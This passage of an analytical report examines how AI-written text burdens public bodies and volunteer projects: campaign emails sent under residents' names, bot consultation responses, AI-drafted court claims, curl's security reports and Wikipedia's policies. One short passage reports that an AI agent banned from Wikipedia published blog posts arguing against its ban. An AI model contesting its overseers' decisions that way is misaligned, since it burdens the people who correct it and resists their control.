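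Still, the denial could be true. Software can vary a letter without a language model, as the synonym-swapping campaigns of 2017 did, and a form that asks people to add a sentence about their own heating bill would also produce personalised letters. Whichever method CiviClick used, the three people who disowned their letters have the same complaint of false attribution, and finding such cases takes the same amount of work.

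In February 2026, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. The South Coast district could not have used such a law to ignore these emails, because it never established which of them, if any, AI had written.

### Why the board voted no

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, since most items on the board's agenda attract only a handful of comments. The district's spokeswoman would not say whether they had. The board also faced pressure from several other sources to vote no.

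Klink described the emails as one part of a larger effort, in which almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. Before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board in a letter that his office would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. His threat had some precedent, because a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. Matt Vespa, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, called the letter frivolous and argued that the South Coast rules were different because they did not prohibit any sales.

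More than 200 people signed up to speak at the meeting, which lasted six hours. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), a critical account from an environmental law centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes large groups on both sides. Supporters included a sheet metal workers' union and a woman who spoke while holding her small child. Opponents included SoCalGas, estate agents and officials from Orange County and the inland cities.

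The members who voted no mostly talked about money. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, said that Californians were struggling and that poverty was a health issue too. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, objected that the rules targeted ordinary people instead of refineries or ports. Carlos Rodriguez, from the city of Yorba Linda, said that the proposal had made some local people angry enough to "run him out of town". His remark is the best evidence in Legal Planet's account that a member was worried about public anger, but it doesn't show that he learned of that anger through CiviClick.

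Nguyen and Rodriguez later explained the result in *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (Orange County Board of Supervisors, 2025). They put the cost of the rules at $7 billion, or thousands of dollars for each household that had to replace appliances and rewire. They credited "an effort to educate the public" and what they said were more than 250 people who had spoken out against the rules. The Los Angeles Times gives about the same number for everyone who took part, including supporters. They also wrote that this was the first time in over 25 years that the AQMD board had voted down a regulation its staff recommended.

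They also wrote that they "immediately knew" their constituents opposed the rules, and that they had worked to "galvanize concern". So the emails can't have converted these two, who were campaigning against the rules themselves. Of the other five who voted no, some may have assumed that each email came from a voter. Others may have listened to the mayors, worried about a lawsuit or thought the rules too expensive. Nothing published so far shows how much each of these influences mattered, and Klink's claim that CiviClick made "the ultimate difference" remains unproven.

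The district had little trouble answering the arguments in the emails and letters. Staff noticed that many opponents mistakenly believed the rules would force homeowners to switch to electric appliances, so they published one "myths versus facts" sheet for everyone. They repeated the correction in a presentation at the start of the June meeting, but many speakers still talked about gas bans and "forced electrification." If the emails did sway the board, they probably did so through the number of opponents they seemed to represent, and correcting the mistake doesn't reduce that number.

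After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7–4 to consider weaker ones. It had announced no timetable for them by the time Takemura wrote.

### Similar disputes elsewhere

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the business-backed Bay Area Council organised a group called the Common Sense Coalition, which emailed the board of the regional air district through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had never sent the messages that bore their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

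In North Carolina, CiviClick helped produce mass emails in favour of a gas pipeline. E&E News reported in 2025 that two county commissioners wrote back to people they took for constituents and learned that those people hadn't sent any emails and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

The Chronicle's ten cases and the commissioners' two show that false attribution happened, but not how common it was, because nobody has published how many other senders confirmed their messages. In both places, somebody had to contact the supposed senders one at a time to find these cases. The commissioners found theirs by accident while replying to constituents as part of their job.

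### Britain's consultation on smoking and vaping

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about a plan to permanently ban tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards, and about measures to stop children vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. People could answer as many questions on the online form as they liked. Most questions offered boxes to tick, and 27 also had space for up to 300 words of comment.

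The form had received 118,756 responses when it closed after eight weeks. The Department of Health and Social Care classed 90,835 of them, or 76%, as the work of bots (automated programs). The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that the suspect data did not fit the path a person filling in the form by hand would have followed. Many of the responses were duplicates, and they arrived at high speed from a small number of internet addresses. The department discarded the suspect responses and analysed the remaining 27,921.

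Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later used a freedom of information request to find out what the discarded responses contained. They published the results in the journal Tobacco Control in October 2026, as *Examining the nature of bot responses to public health consultations*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives a detailed summary. None of the 90,835 responses contained any free text. All but two answered exactly three questions, and over 99.9% of those disagreed with restricting disposable vapes. The same number gave social media as how they had heard about the consultation.

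Counting those responses would have reversed the result. Among the responses the department kept, 79.6% of people who answered the question supported restrictions on disposable vapes and 18% opposed them. With the suspected bot responses included, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose them.

According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), almost all the automated responses focused on that single question. On a separate question, 69% of the people who answered said the restrictions should take the form of a ban. If the bots skipped that question, a count that included their responses would have shown an odd combination of a large majority against any restriction and a large majority for the strictest one available.

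Ministers cited the count when they announced the ban. The UK government's *Disposable vapes banned to protect children's health* described support among responses as overwhelming, at "nearly 70%". In its full response the department gave other reasons, including litter, fire risk and the low price that made disposables attractive to children. It also called the case "finely balanced", because the same products help some adults stop smoking. If a fake majority against the ban had been left in the data, opponents could have cited the count instead of ministers, but the government had proposed the restrictions itself and might well have imposed them anyway. The ban went ahead, and the wider Tobacco and Vapes Act became law in April 2026.

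### Who sent the British responses, and with what

Several news outlets described the senders as AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*, attributed the responses to "artificial intelligence bots", and the Guardian called the episode possibly the first coordinated attempt to use AI to derail British health policy. Maani and Gilmore wrote only of bots and automated responses. A short script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times, and programmers were writing such scripts long before language models existed. The responses contained no free text, so nothing in them could show that a language model was used. Someone may have asked a chatbot to write the script, but no evidence of that has come out.

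Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the department's classification themselves. The department refused their first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It then refused to release the technical and demographic data behind the suspect responses, citing exemptions in the freedom of information law, and finally gave them only the answers. The classification is still probably right, because 90,833 real people are unlikely to have skipped the rest of a long questionnaire to answer the same three questions, nearly all of them in the same way.

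The sender is still unknown. Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and was consistent with the tobacco industry's record of mass submissions. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, campaigns accounted for 665,989 of 668,433 responses. But the department's figures don't clearly implicate tobacco companies. Respondents had to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and of those who declared links and answered the question, 64% favoured restricting disposable vapes. Companies that make or sell disposables had a more obvious motive, and the department did not ask about links to the vaping industry.

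### The cost of checking who sent a comment

The British department faced more than four times as many suspect responses as the South Coast district but had a much easier job. It ran the form, so it could see where each response came from, how fast the responses arrived and which path each one took through the questions. Once officials recognised the pattern, a computer could apply the same test to every response. Removing a million bot responses would have taken little more work than removing 90,000.

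The South Coast district received emails that had already passed through a company's system, which removed most of those clues. Each email carried the name of a person who might well exist and agree with it. The district could check this directly only by asking that person, so every email added work, and 97% of the people it asked did not answer.

Discarding genuine comments by mistake also does more harm when the comments look individual. If the department discarded a real response that it had marked as suspect, one person lost three ticked answers in a survey. If the district had thrown out all 20,000 emails, it would have disregarded at least two residents who had confirmed that they meant what they sent, and possibly thousands more.

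The two outcomes don't prove that filtering decides policy. British ministers were consulting on their own proposal and had a parliamentary majority, while the South Coast board was divided and some of its members were campaigning against the staff's plan. The board might have rejected the rules even without the emails from CiviClick.

It is also unclear how well the British filter would work against a more careful sender. The department removed only responses it could "unambiguously" identify as automated, so the 27,921 it kept may include automated ones that were harder to identify. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", and that future campaigns may be harder to catch.

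A sender could have made these responses harder to catch for very little money. Adding a different comment to each of the 90,835 responses would have cost about $90 at a tenth of a cent per text, the price from the 2024 study of election disinformation. The sender would also have had to spread the responses across many internet addresses and follow the form's normal path. Invented comments that got through would have affected both the percentages and what the public appeared to be worried about, because the department used software to sort individuals' comments into groups, and officials looked at typical words and sample quotations to name the themes.

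## AI-written complaints, court claims and information requests

Many people who use AI to write to a public body are writing for themselves rather than for a campaign. They want a benefit, a repair or a document, and they sign their own names. Officials usually can't discard these messages, as an editor can discard letters, because the law entitles the sender to an answer. They usually can't group them either, as they could comments on a proposed rule, because the facts differ from person to person, as in disputes over housing costs. The number of distinct arguments, *d*, is therefore close to the number of submissions, *n*.

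### The search for flooded services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for cases of agentic flooding in 12 countries. They use the term when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. Their definition of "agents" includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web. In almost every case they found, a chatbot wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand.

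They call an increase in the number of requests quantitative flooding and an increase in their complexity qualitative flooding. A chatbot that tells people which benefits they qualify for may increase the number of applications, while one that drafts their letters may make each letter longer. The two kinds of flooding can need different remedies, since limiting each person to one request doesn't prevent a 300-page request.

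To build their dataset, the researchers had an AI model with web search suggest services in 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts. It named 2,288 candidates. A service entered the dataset only if it passed three tests:

- There was a plausible way for AI to make requests to that service easier.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- A government source or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

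AI models gathered and criticised the evidence on each candidate, and the first author reviewed their recommendations. The AI fees came to about $200. Fewer than one candidate in twenty passed, leaving 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. The researchers recorded that requests became more numerous in 60% of cases, more complex in 90%, and both in half. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases. Most senders acted in good faith, but some did not, including people in Brazil who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

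The strain so far is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to loosen legal duties to respond, but less disruption than earlier mass comment campaigns caused. The more serious cases involved court claims and objections to property tax valuations. People can gain money from either, and until recently difficult paperwork kept many from trying.

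### How far the dataset can be trusted

Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim and don't estimate how common flooding is. Only 25 of their 84 cases have figures for volume over time. Demand for some of the 12 services they plot began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

They argue that any other explanation would have to account for independent mistakes by many officials in many countries. But the mistakes needn't be independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and a chatbot is a more comfortable explanation for a backlog than their office's bad decisions. The third test also excluded every surge that nobody had blamed on AI, so the dataset can't show how often demand rises for other reasons.

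Officials can be more confident that AI has made cases more complex than that it has increased their number. A judge who finds an invented ruling in a 300-page claim has good reason to think that AI wrote the claim. But the judge can't tell from the text whether, without AI, the claimant would have written three pages or not gone to court at all.

### Germany's social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about pensions, health insurance, disability support and welfare benefits. Claimants pay no court fees. Those who can't wait for a full lawsuit can file an emergency application for a provisional ruling.

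Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 that some of these courts largely attribute to AI. Official statistics for the large states of Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia and the city of Duisburg show smaller increases. The table uses figures from Hessisches Landessozialgericht's annual report, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026); Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026); and Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026).

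| New cases | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, all cases | 23,289 | 17,067 | 20,330 | +19% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, lawsuits only | 80,052 | 60,671 | 66,308 | +9% |
| Duisburg, all cases | 13,343 | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13% |

All three totals were still well below those of 2016, before people could use chatbots to write their claims. Emergency applications grew much faster. In Duisburg they rose 53%, from 705 to 1,080, and the court thinks AI was a major cause. New cases of all kinds have continued to increase in Hesse, where 6,138 arrived in the first quarter of 2026, 46% more than a year earlier. At that pace the year's total would exceed 24,500, more than in 2016. Emergency applications made up 23% of the first-quarter cases, compared with 15% in 2025.

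The rise in cases may also have causes other than AI. Wilhelm Wolf, the president of Hesse's higher social court, attributes it to a weak economy and the cost of living, and treats AI as an additional problem that makes each case more work. In Hesse, cases about basic income support for jobseekers rose by 42% in 2025, but cases about accident insurance did not rise, although people with accident claims can use the same chatbots. This pattern is consistent with growing hardship, but also with the court's observation that claimants use AI most in disputes about welfare benefits, where they struggle to find a lawyer.

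Duisburg's figures raise a similar doubt. Lawsuits about basic income support rose by only 1% in 2025, while emergency applications on the same subject rose by 45%. A chatbot makes both equally easy to write, so ease of writing can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps more people were in urgent need, or chatbots led people to choose the faster procedure. The court also mentions that a regional authority changed its rules on assistants for children in nurseries, and the resulting disputes mostly reached the court as emergency applications.

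Emergency cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, rose nationally by 125% between January and July 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, according to *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026). Lawsuits rose by 19%, and objections, which people send to the jobcentre before they sue, rose by 31%. The figures come from a study presented by advice groups and a lawyers' association. It lists financial pressure on people with low incomes as one possible explanation.

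The courts' accounts of how AI has changed their work are more consistent. Judges in Duisburg regularly find arguments based on invented laws or rulings. Judges in Hesse say they have to read the long submissions in full and work through the reasoning, even though the facts described are often wrong. When a judge asks a claimant a question, the reply may be another long AI-written text that answers it only partly and adds new false references. Some claimants trust the chatbot's view of the law more than the court's.

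No court has published figures on how much longer an AI-written case takes. Schmitz and colleagues mention submissions of more than 4,000 pages, which would take over 130 hours to read at an illustrative two minutes a page. Typical cases are far shorter, but even a modest increase in the work per case can add substantially to a court's workload. If each of Hesse's cases took 20% more work than a year earlier, the 46% rise in the number of cases would mean a 75% rise in total workload.

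### Ombudsmen and information requests

Some British bodies report an effect from AI, while others report only growing demand. The Financial Ombudsman Service has seen a sharp increase in complaints drafted with AI, according to *When AI floods government services* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO. In TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, public servants blame chatbots for making complaints longer and more numerous.

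The Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints from social housing tenants in England, closed more than 40,000 enquiries and complaints in 2024–25. Housing Today's *Housing Ombudsman case determinations up 30% on last year* reports that volumes were 9% higher than a year earlier. The figures don't separate out complaints written with AI, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase AI caused. The ombudsman issued 7,008 decisions that year, up from 5,465, and upheld roughly 85% of the cases it investigated. Complaints can therefore rise in number and still be mostly well founded, at least among those that get a full investigation.

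Landlords pay for this work through an annual fee. With complaints still rising, the Housing Ombudsman (2026) raised the fee by 20% for 2026–27, from £8.03 to £9.64 per home, which pays for more staff. By contrast, Hesse's social courts had 82 judges' posts in both 2024 and 2025, despite 19% more cases.

It is harder to judge the value of freedom of information requests, because the person asking doesn't have to show that anyone did anything wrong. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for them, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. British law already gives officials some protection. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* lists a cost limit and rules against vexatious or repeated requests. In its guidance, the information regulator tells officials to consider a request's burden, motive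 and value, and does not focus on how someone produced it.

A cost limit caps *a*, the hours one answer can take, but it can also block a serious request, such as Maani and Gilmore's first one to Britain's health department. It does little about many small requests from different people.

Invented references add work in other services too. TNO describes a Dutch case in which a municipality and a court both spent a great deal of time refuting arguments based on nonexistent sources, probably invented by ChatGPT. The claimant may well have believed the sources were real, but checking them takes just as long either way.

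### The argument that cheap writing is a gain in access

The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders welcome much of this new writing. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), they point out that rich and powerful people have long hired others to turn their ideas into persuasive prose, and that AI offers similar help to everyone else. They object to using it to deceive, for example when a lobbyist writes many letters and passes them off as the views of individual citizens. By this standard, the California emails sent without people's knowledge were wrong, but a tenant who asks a chatbot to phrase a real complaint has done nothing wrong.

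They accept that people may rely on AI for legal or historical claims they can't reasonably check, that frivolous AI-written cases that clog the courts harm society, and that the people who have to handle these submissions can't cope with the extra volume. So the value of the access depends on whether people who write with AI get something they were entitled to, and on how much longer everyone else has to wait.

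Without a chatbot, people in the social courts would often have no help at all. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law, according to a document published by the Bundestag, its parliament. Sell reports that the state's legal advice scheme pays a lawyer €42 for advising a client and €102 for representing one in an objection to an authority. Duisburg's court says that people also use AI to overcome language barriers.

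Jobcentres also make many wrong decisions. In 2025, between a quarter and a third of completed objections against them led to at least a partial correction, as did about a third of completed lawsuits. The administration's own errors or omissions decided 51% of the successful objections. Some people who would once have accepted a wrong decision because they couldn't write an objection can now write one with AI.

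Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved German claimants' chances. In Saxony, claimants won at least in part in 26.3% of the lawsuits that judges decided in 2022, 23.4% in 2024 and 21.2% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. The decline began before the surge in emergency applications, and the press service calls the change from previous years insignificant. If Saxony's lawsuits take about as long as those in Duisburg and Hesse, which average more than a year, many of those decided in 2025 began before the surge.

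Emergency applications are a better test because judges decide them within weeks. In Hesse in 2025, judges ruled on 53% of these applications. Applicants won 10% of those cases completely and another 6% in part, so most people who got a ruling lost. But the court gives no comparable rate for earlier years, and some cases that ended without a ruling may have turned out well for the applicant.

More people could get what they are owed even if the success rate falls. Suppose 1,000 people a year used to apply and 20% won, and now 2,000 apply and 16% win. The number of winners has risen from 200 to 320, while the number of losers has risen by 880. Whether this is better overall depends on how much the 120 additional winners needed the money and how long the 880 additional losers kept others waiting.

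So far the delays are smaller than the warnings suggest. In August 2026 the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned in an interview that emergency cases written with AI could block the courts (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*). The statistics for 2025 are mixed. In Hesse, the average lawsuit took 20.7 months, up from 20, but the average emergency case took 1.2 months, down from 1.5. In Duisburg, lawsuits took 13.65 months, down from 14.8, and the length of emergency cases hardly changed. The court in Detmold received 11% more cases and still reduced its backlog slightly (Sozialgericht Detmold, *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*).

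Average durations respond slowly, though, because a court can measure how long a case took only once it has finished. Backlogs grow sooner. Hesse's social courts completed about 4,960 cases a quarter in 2025. If they kept that pace while 6,138 new cases arrived every quarter, their backlog would grow by about 4,700 cases a year, or 18%. The growth could be slower if emergency cases take less work than lawsuits, or faster if AI-written cases take more.

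Some people will probably wait longer than others, because judges have to deal with emergencies first. Duisburg's judges issued 387 emergency orders in 2025, up from 246, and 574 judgments in ordinary lawsuits, down from 636. The court also lost about 6% of its judges' working time that year, so AI-written applications may not have caused the drop in judgments. If they did, people with ordinary claims had to wait longer because of them, including some who wrote short, accurate letters themselves.

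A chatbot also replaces only part of what a lawyer does. Hesse's court values lawyers because they cut a client's story down to what matters and warn clients whose cases are hopeless. Rich people who hired a good lawyer paid for this help as well as the writing. Chatbots could in principle provide it too, but judging by the submissions in Hesse, many claimants either don't get it or don't follow it.

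Schneier and Sanders's argument still holds for people whose claims are sound, but courts can't identify those people without reading their claims. Any filing fee would therefore apply to sound and unsound claims alike. In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-written emergency applications, possibly including a fee, the newspaper taz reported. Hesse's court has also suggested ending free access, noting that legal aid protects poor claimants in other German courts. But people who apply for emergency income support usually have very little money, so many would need that aid, and someone would have to check their finances before a judge could consider the claim.

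## Volunteers who must answer AI-written text at curl and Wikipedia

Unlike an overloaded court, which can ask the state for more judges, a volunteer project rarely has anyone to turn to for more people. Many of those who deal with AI-written text in these projects do it in their spare time. No law requires them to answer it, but ignoring a report of a security hole can be dangerous when billions of devices run the software.

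curl is software of that kind. It is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, and its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and servers hold about 30 billion copies of it. Anyone may report a suspected vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Such a report is an argument that the flaw exists, and if the argument is wrong, someone on curl's security team has to find out why. Stenberg regularly publishes figures on these reports, so the burden is easier to count here than in the social courts.

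### What a false report costs

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 the programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. At that rate, a report with a one in a hundred chance of being right was worth $11 on average to the person who sent it, and a chatbot could write one for almost nothing.

Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that curl received about two vulnerability reports a week in the first half of 2025. Only about 5% identified genuine vulnerabilities, a much lower share than in earlier years, and he classed about 20% as "AI slop". The rest revealed no vulnerability but weren't obviously AI-written. He often suspected AI in those too, though a bad report takes the same work to refute whoever wrote it.

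Three or four of the team's seven members spent half an hour to three hours apiece on each report, so a report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. One report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each vulnerability it found. Stenberg works on curl full time, but his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and a single false report could use up all three.

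It was hard to tell from the titles that the reports were bad. Stenberg's list of 21 bad reports includes "Stack-based Buffer Overflow in TELNET NEW_ENV Option Handling", which sounds like a genuine bug. The alleged bug would let curl write past the end of a block of memory. To refute a claim like that, a programmer has to find the relevant code and work out whether any input could cause the overflow.

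Stenberg tried penalties first. In May 2025 he announced that reporters would have to declare any use of AI and that the team would instantly ban anyone who sent slop (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said curl had not yet received a valid report made with AI help. Bans were a weak threat because a banned person could open a new account. Some people suggested charging a refundable fee for each report. Stenberg thought a fee would be hostile for a project meant to be open, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the website that handled its reports, had any way to collect one.

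On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards and moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake. The team went back to HackerOne on 1 March without bringing back the rewards.

### Better reports and more work

Reports were much better from March onwards. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. About 15–16% of reports now identified genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and a growing share of the others described real bugs that had no effect on security. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By May curl was getting more than one a day, and it received 18 within 24 hours on one Thursday, a public holiday in Sweden. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026, 18 reports would have been two months' worth two years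 earlier.

Dropping the reward may have put off some careless reporters, but it can't explain why the number of reports went up, or why maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. In etn.se's *New problem*, he mainly credits better tools. That seems right, and AI had already shown some promise before the reward ended. In February, *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reported on a talk in which Stenberg complained about worthless reports but also said that AI tools sometimes found flaws other tools had missed.

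Even good tools produce some false claims. In late October 2026, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, the project received an automated email that reported 45 findings. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he used a script and a lot of manual work to turn them into separate entries in curl's public issue tracker, adding them over several days to soften the impact on the team. Each entry was first labelled as needing assessment. A maintainer then had to read the text, which was always long, and decide whether the problem existed and whether it could harm anyone.

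One of the 45 reports presented curl's correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended a patch that would have created the vulnerability the report described. A test program could have shown how curl behaves in that situation, but only somebody who knew how it should behave could tell that the report was wrong.

Of the other 44 findings, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. So 41 of the 45 findings were worth fixing, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. Many AI-written reports now include a small program that triggers the problem, so maintainers can quickly check that it is real. A person still has to decide whether the problem is a vulnerability, and the scanner was wrong about that in 40 of the 45 cases.

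A correct report takes more work than a false one. After confirming the flaw, the team still has to judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss it all with the person who reported it (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty had paid for in its first six years.

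### Why good reports are a different problem

A team that receives mostly false reports can save time by rejecting them faster, but if it rejects a true one, the flaw stays in billions of devices. Stenberg points out that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. In October curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one rated "high", a severity curl had given only two others since 2021. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have used it to run its own code on a machine uploading a file. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found it with the company's scanner. If a rule had let curl's team ignore AI-written text, as SB 1159 would let Californian agencies do, the team might have missed this report.

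Working on a true report also removes a flaw from the software, while refuting an invented one leaves the software as it was. The number of serious flaws in a program is finite, so the reports might level off within a few years, as one person suggested to Stenberg. But trivial flaws may never run out. Stenberg says curl's options can be combined in an almost infinite number of ways, and AI tools keep finding combinations that misbehave but that nobody would ever use.

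Answering security reports also takes time away from curl's other work. In June Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list for not reviewing more of the code changes that others had contributed. In July the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Maintainers felt better within days and returned to work they had neglected, and no emergency came up. But a pause mostly postpones reports, and in August the team had to start answering them again.

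Since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this does not reduce the work per report and that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. He considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the international catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so someone else would list a genuine flaw if curl refused to. The team instead became stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. More paid developers would help most, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for them, though he doesn't expect much to change.

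### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia's volunteers make decisions through argument. Before deleting an article, editors normally discuss it for seven days and look for a consensus, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. A page that a chatbot wrote in a minute could therefore occupy several people for a week. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that bogus content was a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

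In 2025, the English Wikipedia adopted a policy that lets administrators delete a page without discussion if only a language model could plausibly have written it and nobody seems to have checked it. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives examples of the evidence. These include leftover chatbot phrases, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and citations to papers that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject, such as beetle research in a computer science article. An administrator can spot a leftover phrase in seconds. Checking a citation takes longer, but one invented paper is enough to delete the whole page, so nobody has to refute the page sentence by sentence.

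These signs catch only careless users. In March 2026, editors banned AI-generated content from new and existing articles, with exceptions for translation and for polishing one's own writing. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and most supported the ban (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The guideline also warns against punishing people for their style alone, since some people write like a language model without using one. This protects honest editors but makes each case more work to prove.

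A later guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, moves much of the checking onto whoever wants to keep the text. Once editors have established that someone has a history of adding AI-written material, anyone may undo that person's edits from the same period without reviewing each one. Other editors can restore the text, but they must first check all of it against its sources. Presumptive removal is allowed only if the person is inactive, has agreed to the cleanup or has been blocked for AI use, or if editors have agreed to the removal on a noticeboard. The rule saves time because a single investigation can cover hundreds of edits, but it will sometimes remove accurate text that nobody has time to check and restore.

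The English Wikipedia has gentler rules for discussions than for articles. Editors may strike out or hide comments obviously written by AI, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*. Wikipedia's page on large language models strongly discourages people from using AI for comments without saying so, and an explanatory page warns blocked users that administrators will probably reject an appeal that looks AI-written. The German Wikipedia is stricter. Its editors voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 to ban AI-written text from discussions as well as articles, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

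Hiding a comment means nobody has to reply to it. Otherwise one person with a chatbot could keep a dispute going for as long as the other side had the patience to respond. Wikipedia editors have already banned an AI agent called Tom, which had been adding articles. It then published blog posts arguing against the ban, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, but editors no longer had to answer its arguments.

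The amount of cleanup work is much less clear at Wikipedia than at curl. Huang et al. (2026), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimate that language models have affected articles by about 1% in certain categories, but this doesn't measure how many pages need repair or how long a repair takes. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that the share of AI-written text in new articles is growing. It also cites research in which AI made complex editing tasks easier but left editors responsible for checking the results.

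Some of that checking now starts with software. Wiki Education, a charity that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, runs their edits through an AI detector called Pangram and automatically emails anyone whose text it flags. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) says the charity treats a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. Used this way, the detector reduces the number of texts to check, but each one still takes as long to check.

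### How Reddit's moderators look for AI text

Volunteers moderate Reddit's separate forums, called subreddits, each of which has its own rules. *The Gray Area* (2026) cites an estimate that their work is worth at least $3.4 million a year. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) collected the rules of tens of thousands of subreddits in the summer of 2023. Only 4% of the subreddits had rules about AI, but 20% of the largest 1% did. The researchers then interviewed 15 moderators from communities that restrict AI-written content. Together they moderated more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members.

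The moderators looked for signs of AI use in the text and in how an account behaved, which they found slow and knew was unreliable. Some also used automated detectors, but none trusted one to decide alone. They were careful about accusing anyone, since a false accusation can drive away a sincere member. Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which detectors wrongly flagged the writing of non-native English speakers more often than that of native speakers. Some moderators said that once they had explained their rules, AI text became no worse than other bad posts. Overall, though, it added to the work of moderators who already had too much to do.

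The study doesn't show how many hours of work AI-written text added. Its participants came from communities that had already decided AI was a problem, and they described the chatbots of 2023, which were easier to recognise than today's. They also knew only about the AI-written text they had caught. In a later persuasion experiment, researchers posted AI-written comments on the subreddit r/changemyview without telling its members. More recent work cited in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) still finds that moderators often lack reliable tools and depend on laborious review.

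### A company where output doubled

More output doesn't always cause visible trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. The average developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

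Normally a colleague reviews each change before it goes into the product. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 changes the company used to handle.

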